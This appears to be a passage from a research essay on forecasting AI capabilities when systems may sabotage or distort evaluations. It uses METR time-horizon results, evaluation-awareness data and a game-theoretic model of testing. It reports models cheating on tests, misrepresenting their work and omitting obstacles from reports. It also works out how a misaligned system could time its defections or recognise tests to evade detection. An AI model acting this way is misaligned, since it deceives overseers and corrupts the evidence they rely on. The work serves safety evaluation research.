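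People have long disputed whether such ranges are useful. The statistician William Cochran, who with two colleagues had suggested worst-case calculations for missing survey answers in 1954, later decided that the resulting errors were too large for the calculations to be useful. For a forecast, the usefulness of the range depends on q. With p at 0.6, a q of 0.02 gives a range from 0.588 to 0.608, which hardly anyone would mind. Raising q to 0.5 widens the range to 0.30 to 0.80. If the forecaster gives no q, as in Chalmers's argument, the overall probability could be anywhere between 0 and 1, even with a p of 0.9.

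### Observing no intervention and preventing it

"If no system intervenes" can mean that the systems turn out not to intervene, or that somebody stops them from doing so. The two readings can give different probabilities.

Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, the milestone arrives, and there is a 0.4 probability that AI systems intervene. If it is slow, the milestone does not arrive and no system intervenes. Out of 100 possible futures, 50 are fast, and systems intervene in 20 of those. A forecaster who learns only that no system intervened can rule out those 20. The milestone arrives in 30 of the remaining 80, so its probability is 0.375. If somebody instead prevents intervention and changes nothing else, the forecaster can't rule out any futures. The milestone arrives in 50 of the 100, so its probability is 0.5.

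The gap arises because only capable systems can intervene, so the absence of intervention is evidence that the systems are weak. Of the 80 futures without intervention, 50 are slow, compared with 50 of the original 100. The gap appears even though intervention in this example doesn't affect whether the milestone arrives.

Because of the same effect, r can be higher than p even if systems only ever delay the milestone. A forecaster who expects only delay therefore can't narrow the range for the overall probability by assuming that r is at most p. Suppose that intervention delays the milestone past the date in 5 of the 20 futures where systems intervene, and never speeds it up. The milestone still arrives by the date in the other 15, so r is 0.75, twice the p of 0.375. The overall probability is 0.45, which is also higher than p.

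Medical statisticians have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, discuss a trial of oestrogen therapy for prostate cancer. Some of the men died of cardiovascular disease, and so could no longer die of prostate cancer. One can ask how many men would have died of prostate cancer if doctors had somehow eliminated all other causes of death. One can also ask how many actually die of it, counting a man who dies of heart disease as someone who did not die of prostate cancer. A third measure is the rate of prostate cancer deaths among men who are still alive.

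For AI, the first of these questions corresponds to preventing intervention and the second to the overall probability. The rate among surviving men most closely corresponds to observing no intervention by the systems so far. The parallel is imperfect because death is final, whereas an AI system that hides an ability may only delay its discovery.

A doctor also cannot eliminate all other deaths. Kawahara, McGrath and Young (2025), in *Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics*, call this scenario hard to imagine and usually of no clinical relevance. They use "estimand error" to mean estimating a well-defined quantity other than the one the investigator wanted to know. The two quantities can even differ in sign, so that a treatment appears harmful on one definition and helpful on the other. They suggest that investigators consider asking instead about a modified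 treatment that keeps the effect of interest but has no effect on other deaths.

A forecaster can likewise replace "prevent intervention and change nothing else" with a particular safeguard, such as having people check every experiment that an AI system proposes. If this stopped all intervention but slowed research enough for the milestone to arrive in only 40 of the 50 fast futures, the forecast under the safeguard would be 0.4. That is lower than the 0.5 for prevention that changes nothing else, but it is based on a safeguard that a laboratory could actually use.

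Planners usually need a forecast of this kind. As Sarma and colleagues observe, someone who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given action would change that chance. A planner who took 0.375 as the probability of the milestone if the systems were successfully controlled would be too relaxed, because controlling them would not slow progress in the fast world.

Forecasters seldom make clear which reading they intend. A model with no term for intervention is closer to the preventing reading, because omitting that term leaves every other input unchanged. Survey respondents could take the condition either way. If they are asked to assume that science continues without major disruption, one might imagine the disruptions removed, while another might infer that AI stayed too weak to cause any.

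### Stating and scoring the condition

A condition of no intervention is usable only if it specifies the behaviour it excludes. People can check whether "no AI system deliberately fails a capability test or does poor research on purpose", but "no interference" is too vague to check. The AI Futures modellers' condition that development goes as fast as is "technically feasible" leaves it unclear whether sabotage counts. The wording should cover attempts to speed AI up as well as attempts to slow it down.

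A conditional forecast also needs a way to tell whether its condition held. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey treat asserting a hedged law as a kind of promise to identify the interfering factor each time the law fails. Similarly, a forecaster who blames intervention for a missed date should give evidence other than the missed date itself, such as logs in which a system planned to fail a test.

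If evaluators miss some interventions, the success rate they observe can differ from an accurate forecast even when everyone is honest. Suppose there are 100 forecasts with p at 0.6 and q at 0.2, and evaluators detect half of all interventions. They set aside the 10 forecasts where they detect intervention and score the other 90, which include 10 with undetected intervention. The milestone arrives in 48 of the 80 cases without intervention and in anywhere from none to all of those 10. The observed success rate is therefore between 53% and 64%, even though the forecaster's 60% was correct.

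People are also more likely to look for sabotage after a miss than after a success. Suppose 40 of 100 forecasts miss and there was no intervention. If the forecaster blames half the misses on intervention and excludes them, the success rate will appear to be 60 out of 80, or 75%, instead of 60%. To avoid this, someone other than the forecaster should check for intervention in the same way whether or not the milestone arrived.

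The forecaster should also give a value or range for q, covering the same period as p. If p is 0.6 and q could be anything from 0.05 to 0.3, the overall probability lies between 0.42 and 0.72. Both ends of that range come from the highest plausible q, 0.3, so it is most useful to find out how high q could be. There is little evidence on this, and q could change once systems can read the forecast.

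The number an honest forecaster should report depends on how the forecast is scored if an intervention occurs. Suppose the probability of the milestone without intervention, p, is 0.6, and the probability of intervention, q, is 0.2. If intervention voids the forecast, as when a bookmaker returns the stakes on a cancelled race, the forecaster should report 0.6. If intervention counts as a miss, the forecaster should report 0.48. If the judge looks only at whether the milestone arrived, the forecaster should report its overall probability, which could be anything from 0.48 to 0.68, depending on how likely the milestone is after an intervention.

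A forecaster can instead estimate the probability that either the milestone or an intervention will occur by the date. That probability is 0.68, the top of the range, and calculating it requires no assumption about r. Young and colleagues describe the medical equivalent, counting deaths from any cause so that a death from another cause can't prevent the outcome from occurring. This forecast suits a planner who would have to act in either event, though someone still has to detect the intervention.

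Voiding is the natural choice for a conditional forecast, but it would leave about 20 of every 100 such forecasts unscored. Those are the cases where forecasters could have learned what happens when systems intervene. Asking for q as a separate forecast partly makes up for this, because a judge can score it whether or not the condition holds.

### Whether a planner can use the condition

The economist Alfred Marshall defended conditions of this sort in 1890. He wrote that economists set other forces aside when they study supply and demand for one commodity, but "do not suppose that they are inert". Economists ignore those forces for a time and bring them back later. Every AI forecast similarly leaves out wars, recessions and earthquakes, because no forecast can include everything.

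An earthquake that destroyed chip factories would delay AI, but earthquakes do not become more likely as AI improves. Intervention by AI systems may well become more likely, because it takes ability. A condition of no intervention that is almost sure to hold for next year's systems could therefore be the first thing to fail around the milestone the planner cares about most. If it fails, the probability is r, which the forecaster never estimated.

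Manski criticises researchers who give an exact answer to an easier question because they cannot give one to the question that matters. He compares them to the drunk who looks for his key under the street lamp because the light is better there. A conditional forecast is open to the same criticism if it reports p without q. If it also reports q, the planner has a range, which is often enough to act on.

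Suppose that preparing for a milestone costs 5 units and avoids a loss of 10 if the milestone arrives. Preparing is worthwhile if the overall probability is above 0.5, but the range from 0.48 to 0.68 includes values above and below that. Manski favours the minimax regret rule, under which the planner chooses the action whose worst shortfall from the best choice is smallest. If the planner prepares and the probability is 0.48, preparing costs 5 and avoids an expected loss of only 4.8, a shortfall of 0.2. If the planner does not prepare and the probability is 0.68, the expected loss is 6.8 when preparing would have cost 5, a shortfall of 1.8. Preparing has the smaller worst shortfall, so under this rule the planner prepares. If preparing cost 3 units, it would be worthwhile at every probability in the range, and the planner would not need the rule.

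This calculation uses the same loss whether or not systems intervened. A milestone that systems had hidden would probably do more harm to someone unprepared, which strengthens the case for preparing. Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar attitude to forecasts in general. They point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, because the consequences would be serious.

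They also recommend that planners agree in advance on observable triggers for reassessing their assumptions, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. A forecaster could let the condition expire when such a trigger occurs, using a small q before it and a new estimate afterward. This works only if the systems cannot hide that the trigger has occurred.

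## How a tested system can distort the evidence

AI systems take part in most of the measurements that would show whether a trigger for reassessing a forecast has occurred, and their behaviour can make the results uncertain. In June 2026, for example, one model's behaviour left evaluators with three estimates of its time horizon, the highest more than 20 times the lowest.

### From test runs to a time horizon

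Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon to express the abilities of AI systems in human terms. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average on which one very slow attempt has less influence than it would on an ordinary mean. An AI agent attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators then fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time:

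chance of success = σ(β(log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the horizon, and β determines how quickly the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the bracket is zero and the chance is 50%. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use the same curve for capabilities in general. In METR's version, log H represents ability and log t represents difficulty.

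The curve averages over tasks that differ considerably. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Deliberate failure would be hardest to notice on the tasks with mixed results, because failed runs are common there.

A model could lower its horizon substantially without failing often. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data put the 50% horizon of GPT-5.4 at about 5.7 hours and its 80% horizon at about 54 minutes. These horizons are about 2.7 doublings apart, so β is about 0.5. With that slope, halving H lowers the chance of success from 50% to 37% on a 5.7-hour task and from 80% to 70% on a 54-minute task. A model could therefore halve its measured horizon by deliberately failing about a quarter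 of the longer tasks it could have completed and an eighth of the shorter ones.

Cheating has the opposite effect on the measured horizon. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary. Metavert reports that, on tasks that take people more than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes in early 2026 to be illegitimate.

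Those long tasks greatly affect a strong model's horizon, and METR has few of them. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. It estimated that 31 of them take people eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31. Five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so a few successes or failures, honest or not, can change the estimate a lot.

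Models also differ widely in how much they cheat. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published CheatBench, a benchmark that measures how often models take forbidden shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* (2026) gives rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the next most honest model, Muse Spark 1.3, and 78% for Grok. A trend line through the best models of several companies therefore joins systems that cheat at very different rates. If a company whose models cheat often took the lead from one whose models seldom do, some of the apparent progress could be cheating that the reviewers missed.

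### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. On the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

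METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

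None of the three treatments is obviously right, because a run in which the model cheated does not show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure assumes that it could not, counting it as a success assumes that it could, and discarding it assumes that the model is as good at the tasks on which it cheated as at others of the same length. In Manski's terms, these runs are missing answers, and the first two treatments resemble his worst-case calculations. They are not strict limits, though, because even 11.3 hours could be too high if reviewers missed some cheating. Discarding the runs also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which helps explain why that interval is so wide.

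METR judged the model's risk from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research or that the model met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

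This method is reasonable for a decision about risk, since METR only had to know whether the model was below a high threshold. But METR inferred the model's ability partly from the trend, so a forecaster cannot count the result as new evidence that the trend continued. The benchmark scores are not fully independent evidence either, because they came from the developer and a model that cheats on one set of tests may cheat on others.

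OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's post under a confidentiality agreement. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

METR was partly reassured that the misbehaviour was so open. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report cheating, it would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because that model might have learned to evade detection. A fall in detected cheating would therefore make the scores look more trustworthy to a forecaster whether models had stopped cheating or become better at hiding it.

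For several months afterwards, Kokotajlo's fear that METR would largely stop measuring horizons seemed to be coming true. In early October 2026, the newest model in METR's data file was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of about 17.4 hours (interval 8.5 to 55.1 hours). METR had listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a published horizon.

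METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

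Lack of skill is the most likely explanation, since the models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But a model with something to hide would have a reason to design evaluations badly, and its low score would look the same as one caused by lack of skill.

### From hours to dates

In its Time Horizon 1.1 release, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days, or about 4.3 months, among models released since 2023. The 95% interval was 107 to 161 days. At the estimated rate, the horizon would take about 11 months (2.7 doublings) to go from 11.3 to 71 hours, and about 20 months (4.6 doublings) to go from 11.3 to 270 hours. Scoring the same runs differently can therefore move a forecast by more than a year and a half.

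Suppose a forecaster starts from this model in late June 2026 to predict when the horizon will reach a month of work, about 170 hours. A starting horizon of 11.3 hours gives November 2027, and one of 71 hours gives early December 2026. If the starting horizon is 270 hours, the milestone has already passed.

Ordinary statistical uncertainty is also large. The interval from 5 to 40 hours spans three doublings, or 13 months, and the one from 13 to 11,400 hours spans nearly ten, or three and a half years. More runs without cheating would narrow these intervals but would not settle how to score runs in which the system cheated.

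The same distortion amounts to less time when progress is faster. METR found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, which reduces the 20 months to about 13. With the 196-day doubling time it found for the whole period since 2019, the 20 months become two and a half years.

Most forecasters fit a line to many models, so the effect of one bad measurement depends on where in the series it falls. Imagine five models released half a year apart, whose true horizons double every 4.3 months. If the newest one appears 4.6 doublings too capable, the usual least-squares line has a doubling time of 2.6 months. If the middle one has the same error, the slope stays the same, but the whole line moves up by about 0.9 of a doubling, which makes every forecast date four months earlier. The newest models have the most influence on the slope and are also the most able to recognise a test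 or exploit it.

### Concealment and the slope of the trend

A simple formula covers all these cases. Let c be the number of doublings by which a system's behaviour lowers its measured horizon:

log₂(observed horizon) = log₂(true horizon) − c

A model that hides half its true horizon has a c of 1. Cheating alone makes c negative, and if a model both hides ability and cheats, c is the net effect.

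If c is the same for every model, the observed line is parallel to the true one, so the measured rate of progress is still correct. But the observed line reaches each milestone c doubling times late, no matter how far ahead the milestone is.

If c grows as models improve, the observed line is also too flat. Suppose the true horizon doubles three times a year and concealment grows by half a doubling a year. The observed horizon then doubles only 2.5 times a year, so the doubling time appears to be 4.8 months instead of 4. After two years, the systems are hiding one doubling. A milestone that is truly six doublings away will then arrive in two more years. A forecaster sees seven doublings to go at 2.5 a year and predicts 2.8 years. The forecast is nearly ten months late, and the error is larger for more distant milestones.

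Cheating that grows at the same rate would instead inflate apparent progress to 3.5 doublings a year. Models might also hide all ability above some fixed level, perhaps because stricter rules apply there. In that case, c would grow exactly as fast as their true ability, and the observed line would be flat, which could easily be mistaken for a technical plateau.

An observed trend of 2.5 doublings a year could come from honest systems improving at that rate, from systems improving at 3 doublings a year while hiding more of their ability each year, or from systems improving at 2 doublings a year while cheating more each year. A forecaster needs evidence from outside the trend to tell these cases apart.

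Errors in measuring how long people take follow the same arithmetic and give some idea of which distortions matter. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of progress. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks. This was the one bias ErnestScribbler could not test, and it might change the doubling time because, like growing concealment, it would increase along the trend.

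The trend in time horizons can also change slope without any deliberate action by the AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In this analysis, difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's estimates put GPT-4's horizon at under 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, in early 2025, at an hour, so models passed through the easier range in about two years. If the trend had slowed afterwards, a forecaster who suspected sandbagging might have mistaken the effect of this uneven difficulty for deliberate underperformance.

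### Awareness of tests and proven underperformance

A system that plans to do badly on a test generally has to recognise the test first. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, is therefore a warning sign for forecasters, but a system can know it is being tested and still do its best.

Evaluators usually measure awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two such measurements, one from OpenAI's replay of more than 54,000 of its employees' real coding tasks with simulated tools, and one from Apollo Research's own tests of deception and sabotage. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los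 evalúan* (2026) gives the percentages from their comparison.

Anthropic uses a different method for its Claude models. An AI investigator examines Claude's internal activity, and a judge model scores whether Claude privately treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The blogger cheema (2026) collected the results for four models in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

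| Model | Situation | Runs showing awareness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in an OpenAI training run, 2025 | Alignment tests | From 2.0% to 20.6% during training | Apollo Research |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed coding tasks | 2.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks | 9.6% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's deception and sabotage tests | 27.7% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests at the same reasoning effort | 41.1% (50.6% at maximum effort) | OpenAI |
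| Six OpenAI models | Safety test | 57.0% to 83.7% | Infobae |
| The same six models | Comparable real use | 4.6% to 23.5% | Infobae |
| Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's behavioural audit | 32%, 35% and 36% (internal activity) | cheema |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's behavioural audit | 43% (internal activity) | cheema |

Evaluators' situations and methods differ too much for their figures to be compared with one another. But wherever the same evaluator tested newer and older models in the same way, the newer ones showed more awareness of being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as reporting still more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* attributes the trend to capability, since more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, artificial data and obstacles that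 seem designed to provoke a certain behaviour.

Hsu and Arnesen's results show why a model's awareness of being tested is, on its own, poor evidence of distortion. All six models respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test than in real use, so the test made them look worse behaved than they were. When the researchers told a model only that it was in an evaluation, its performance did not change significantly. Its performance improved when they correctly described what the evaluation measured and worsened when they described it incorrectly.

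A similar pattern appeared when the models guessed the test's purpose themselves. They respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts where they guessed correctly, and in 22.8% of attempts where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only approximately match tests with real cases. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models.

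At least one newer model does seem to behave differently when a prompt merely mentions a test. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws.

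These studies concern good behaviour, but a capability forecaster needs to know whether models hold back their abilities, and findings about one may not apply to the other. Girit, Hariharan and Shor, writing in METR's *Notes*, had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish between the two kinds. A model could therefore change its behaviour in a test of honesty but not in a coding test, or the reverse.

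There is much less evidence of underperformance than of awareness. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The same review found many cases of cheating. OpenAI has shown that GPT-6 Astra can underperform when told to. Its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. This does not show that the model is inclined to underperform without being told to.

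When models have deliberately underperformed without being told to, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet planned to do in Apollo's biology test, researchers had given them a reason to. A forecaster in late 2026 therefore has good evidence that cheating raises scores in ordinary capability tests, but no comparable evidence that sandbagging lowers them. Based on what evaluators have measured so far, forecasts that rely on unreviewed scores are more likely to give dates that are too early than too late.

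That judgement depends partly on cheating being easier to see than deliberate failure. A reviewer who reads the record of a cheating run can often find the exploit, but a deliberate failure may look like any other failure. cheema makes the related complaint that Anthropic's latest figures measure how often awareness affected a choice, but not in which direction or by how much. Without the direction and size of the effect, a forecaster can't turn an awareness rate into a value for c.

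### Ranking the inputs by exposure

The figures used in a forecast range from those that a model's behaviour in tests cannot affect to those that depend on the model's descriptions of itself.

Data on chips and spending are the least exposed to this distortion, because a system could affect them only by acting in the wider world, for example by persuading people to invest. But they measure what goes into AI development, so a forecaster still has to estimate what ability a given amount of computing power will produce.

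Training loss on a fixed text is nearly as safe. It measures how poorly a model predicts each next word, and the developer calculates it from the probabilities the model assigns, so the model has no answer to withhold. Training also corrects any habit that makes the predictions worse. The measure is easier to distort if the developer takes it from a finished model that can recognise the text as a test. Even an accurate loss does not show whether a model can complete a week-long project, and the evidence linking the two comes from tests that a model can distort more easily.

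Automatically scored short tasks, such as exam questions or small programming problems, are more vulnerable because the model produces the answer and can give a wrong one on purpose, as the experiment with GPT-6 Astra showed. But cheating is harder than on long tasks if the model has no tools and has not seen the answers. A test can also have thousands of questions, so a few odd results hardly matter.

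Long agentic tasks, in which a model works for many steps with tools, are much more exposed to distortion by the tested model. The tools offer more ways to cheat, and each run has more points at which a deliberate mistake could pass for an honest one. These tasks are also so few that each has a large effect on the result. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. Yet long tasks are the input closest to the work that forecasters are trying to predict.

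Self-reports are the evidence most exposed to distortion, especially when they come from the systems themselves. In OpenAI's tests on coding tasks chosen to tempt models into dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A company that asked its models how much of a project they had completed would be relying on this kind of report.

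Reports from people who use the systems are less exposed to this distortion, but they are still weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a survey in which Anthropic's staff described their use of its models, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's reasons included the small sample, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic had framed the survey and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

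Forecasters can't avoid distortion by using only the inputs a tested system is least able to affect, because these are also the furthest from the abilities they want to predict. But they can check whether the inputs agree. If spending and training loss stayed on trend while horizons on long tasks levelled off, one possible explanation would be that the systems were concealing their abilities. The tests might also have run out of hard tasks, or extra computing power might have stopped improving performance on long tasks.

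## When tests can still bound what a system can do

When a model solves a hard problem without cheating, its success puts a lower bound on what it can do. A failure puts an upper bound on its ability only if there is some reason to think the model did its best, because it may have failed by not trying. A forecaster needs the upper bound to say that a milestone has not arrived yet.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that current evaluations can, with enough effort, establish lower bounds on a system's capabilities but not upper bounds. Even a lower bound requires the system to succeed without cheating, which is why cheating left METR with three estimates of one model's time horizon.

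Developers still rely on upper bounds. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argues that the model can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because tests show that it lacks the necessary stealth or awareness of its situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) weighs such evidence by whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

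A failed test is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model might have held back. Suppose a model is equally likely to have an ability or to lack it, and a model that has it and tries still fails 5% of the time. After one failure, the probability that the model has the ability drops from 50% to about 5%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a capable model would hold back. It would then fail about a third of the time, and one failure would lower the probability only to 25%. Repeating the test hardly helps, because a model that holds back once will probably do so again. If it always does, even a hundred failures in a row leave the probability at 23%.

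### A game of tests and uses

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to work out what a passed test shows about a system that may be acting strategically. In their example, a company has built a coding assistant that can comply, by writing secure code, or defect, by writing code with a security hole. There is a 50% chance the assistant is misaligned, meaning it prefers to defect once people are using it. The company runs 1,000 tests and, if it sees no defection, uses the assistant 10,000 times.

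In the simplest version, a misaligned assistant defects at random on 1% of inputs. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. An aligned assistant always passes, so the odds that an assistant that passes them all is misaligned are below 1 in 20,000.

This calculation assumes that a misaligned assistant defects at the same fixed rate in tests as in real use. But a strategic assistant that recognises every test would comply throughout testing and defect in every real use. Aligned and misaligned assistants would then both be certain to pass, so passing would not change the company's initial estimate of 50%.

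If the assistant can't tell tests from real use, and doesn't remember the tests afterwards, it has to choose one defection rate, p, for both. Suppose each defection in real use is worth 1 to it, and both complying and being kept out of use are worth nothing. Its expected gain is

(1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000p

The first factor is the chance of passing, and the second is the number of harmful acts that follow. A small increase in p raises the second factor at a proportional rate of 1/p and lowers the first at a proportional rate of 1,000/(1 − p). The product of the two factors is greatest when these rates are equal, which gives p = 1/1,001. At this value of p, a misaligned assistant has about a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it commits about 10 harmful acts in 10,000 uses.

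A clean record is weak evidence about such an assistant's aims, since it lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50% to about 27%. But testing has limited the harm to 10 acts out of a possible 10,000. With 2,000 tests, the assistant would be more cautious, so the harm would halve to about 5 acts while the chance of passing would stay at 37%.

The result is sensitive to what the assistant wants. Let N be the number of tests and u the value to the assistant of complying in real use. Kovařík and colleagues give its best rate as

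p = 1 − N / ((N + 1)(1 − u))

If complying is worth even a thousandth as much to the assistant as defecting, its best rate of defection is zero, so it never misbehaves. If it would rather stay unused than comply, with u at −1, its best rate is about a half, and testing would catch it almost at once.

### Partial recognition

Real systems fall somewhere between recognising every test and recognising none. The paper takes its model of these cases from *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024), which studies how hiding whether a task is real can expose or restrain a misaligned system. In the model, each input contains either no clue or a clue that could appear only in a test or only in real use. A misaligned system complies when it is sure it is being tested and defects when it is sure the task is real. When it sees no clue, its best choice depends on how common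 clues are in tests and in real use.

Suppose that 1% of real uses contain a clue that they are real, and that no test contains such a clue. A system that complies unless it sees a clue can pass every test and still commit about 100 harmful acts in 10,000 real uses. Even a million tests would not catch it, because none of them would contain a clue.

Suppose instead that 99% of tests contain a clue that they are tests, and no real use contains one. Only about 10 of the 1,000 tests could then catch the system defecting, so it can defect on about one in ten of the inputs without a clue. Adding more tests or making the existing ones more realistic would reduce the harm.

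| What a misaligned system can recognise | Chance of passing | Harmful acts if it passes | Effect of more tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant: it defects on a fixed 1% of inputs | 1 in 23,000 | 100 | Detection more likely |
| Every test | 100% | 10,000 | None |
| Nothing | 37% | 10 | Less harm |
| 1% of real uses, no tests | 100% | 100 | None |
| 99% of tests, no real uses | 37% | 1,000 | Less harm |

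Evaluators have made some progress towards tests that a system does not recognise as tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares tests that simulate real use with traditional, handcrafted ones. On three measures of evaluation awareness, GPT-5.2's rates in the simulations were within 2.6 times its rates in real use, while its rates in traditional tests were much further from those in real use. Some real use also looks like testing, such as when people try out a model's abilities or ask for help with school assignments.

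These figures measure how often a model suspects it is being tested. In the game, the evaluator's worst case depends on how often a model can be certain it is *not* being tested. A simulation could match real use on average and still lack rare inputs that no evaluator could fake, such as a password that opens a live bank account.

### From conduct to capability

The game models conduct, so its reassuring numbers don't apply to measurements of capability. In the example, the company withholds the assistant after a single defection. The equivalent of defection in a capability test is deliberate failure, but evaluators can't treat every failure as deliberate because honest systems fail too.

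Kovařík and colleagues add a third option, "pretend", in which the system serves its own aims as well as it can without any risk of detection. With this option available, a misaligned system never complies. Sandbagging is close to pretending whenever a deliberate mistake looks like an ordinary one, so a capability forecaster can't rely on the 37% chance of passing or the limit of 10 harmful acts.

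It still matters whether a system can recognize a test. A system that can't tell tests from real use can hide an ability in tests only by hiding it from users as well. A forecast based on those tests would then be right about what users will see for as long as the system kept hiding the ability. But if the system can wait for an unmistakable sign of real use, it can fail every test and show the ability later.

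Capability evaluators, unlike the company in the game, can also train the system on the task and see whether it improves.

### Tasks whose results people can check

Joe Carlsmith, in *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* (2023), asks how far such training can be trusted. According to the hypothesis, if a model that is not wildly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether it has, then existing training techniques can get it to do the task, with rare exceptions. Suppose, for example, that a computer nobody knows how to hack will show a blue banana on its screen only if someone has hacked it. A model is able to hack it but would hate to. Since developers can see at a glance whether the banana has appeared, the hypothesis implies that they can probably train the model to produce it.

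The main argument for the hypothesis is that the knowledge is already in the model, so training only has to bring it out, and checking the results shows how to adjust the model. This differs from the case of a human spy, who can work well for an employer while staying loyal to another country, because nobody adjusts the spy's brain after each piece of work.

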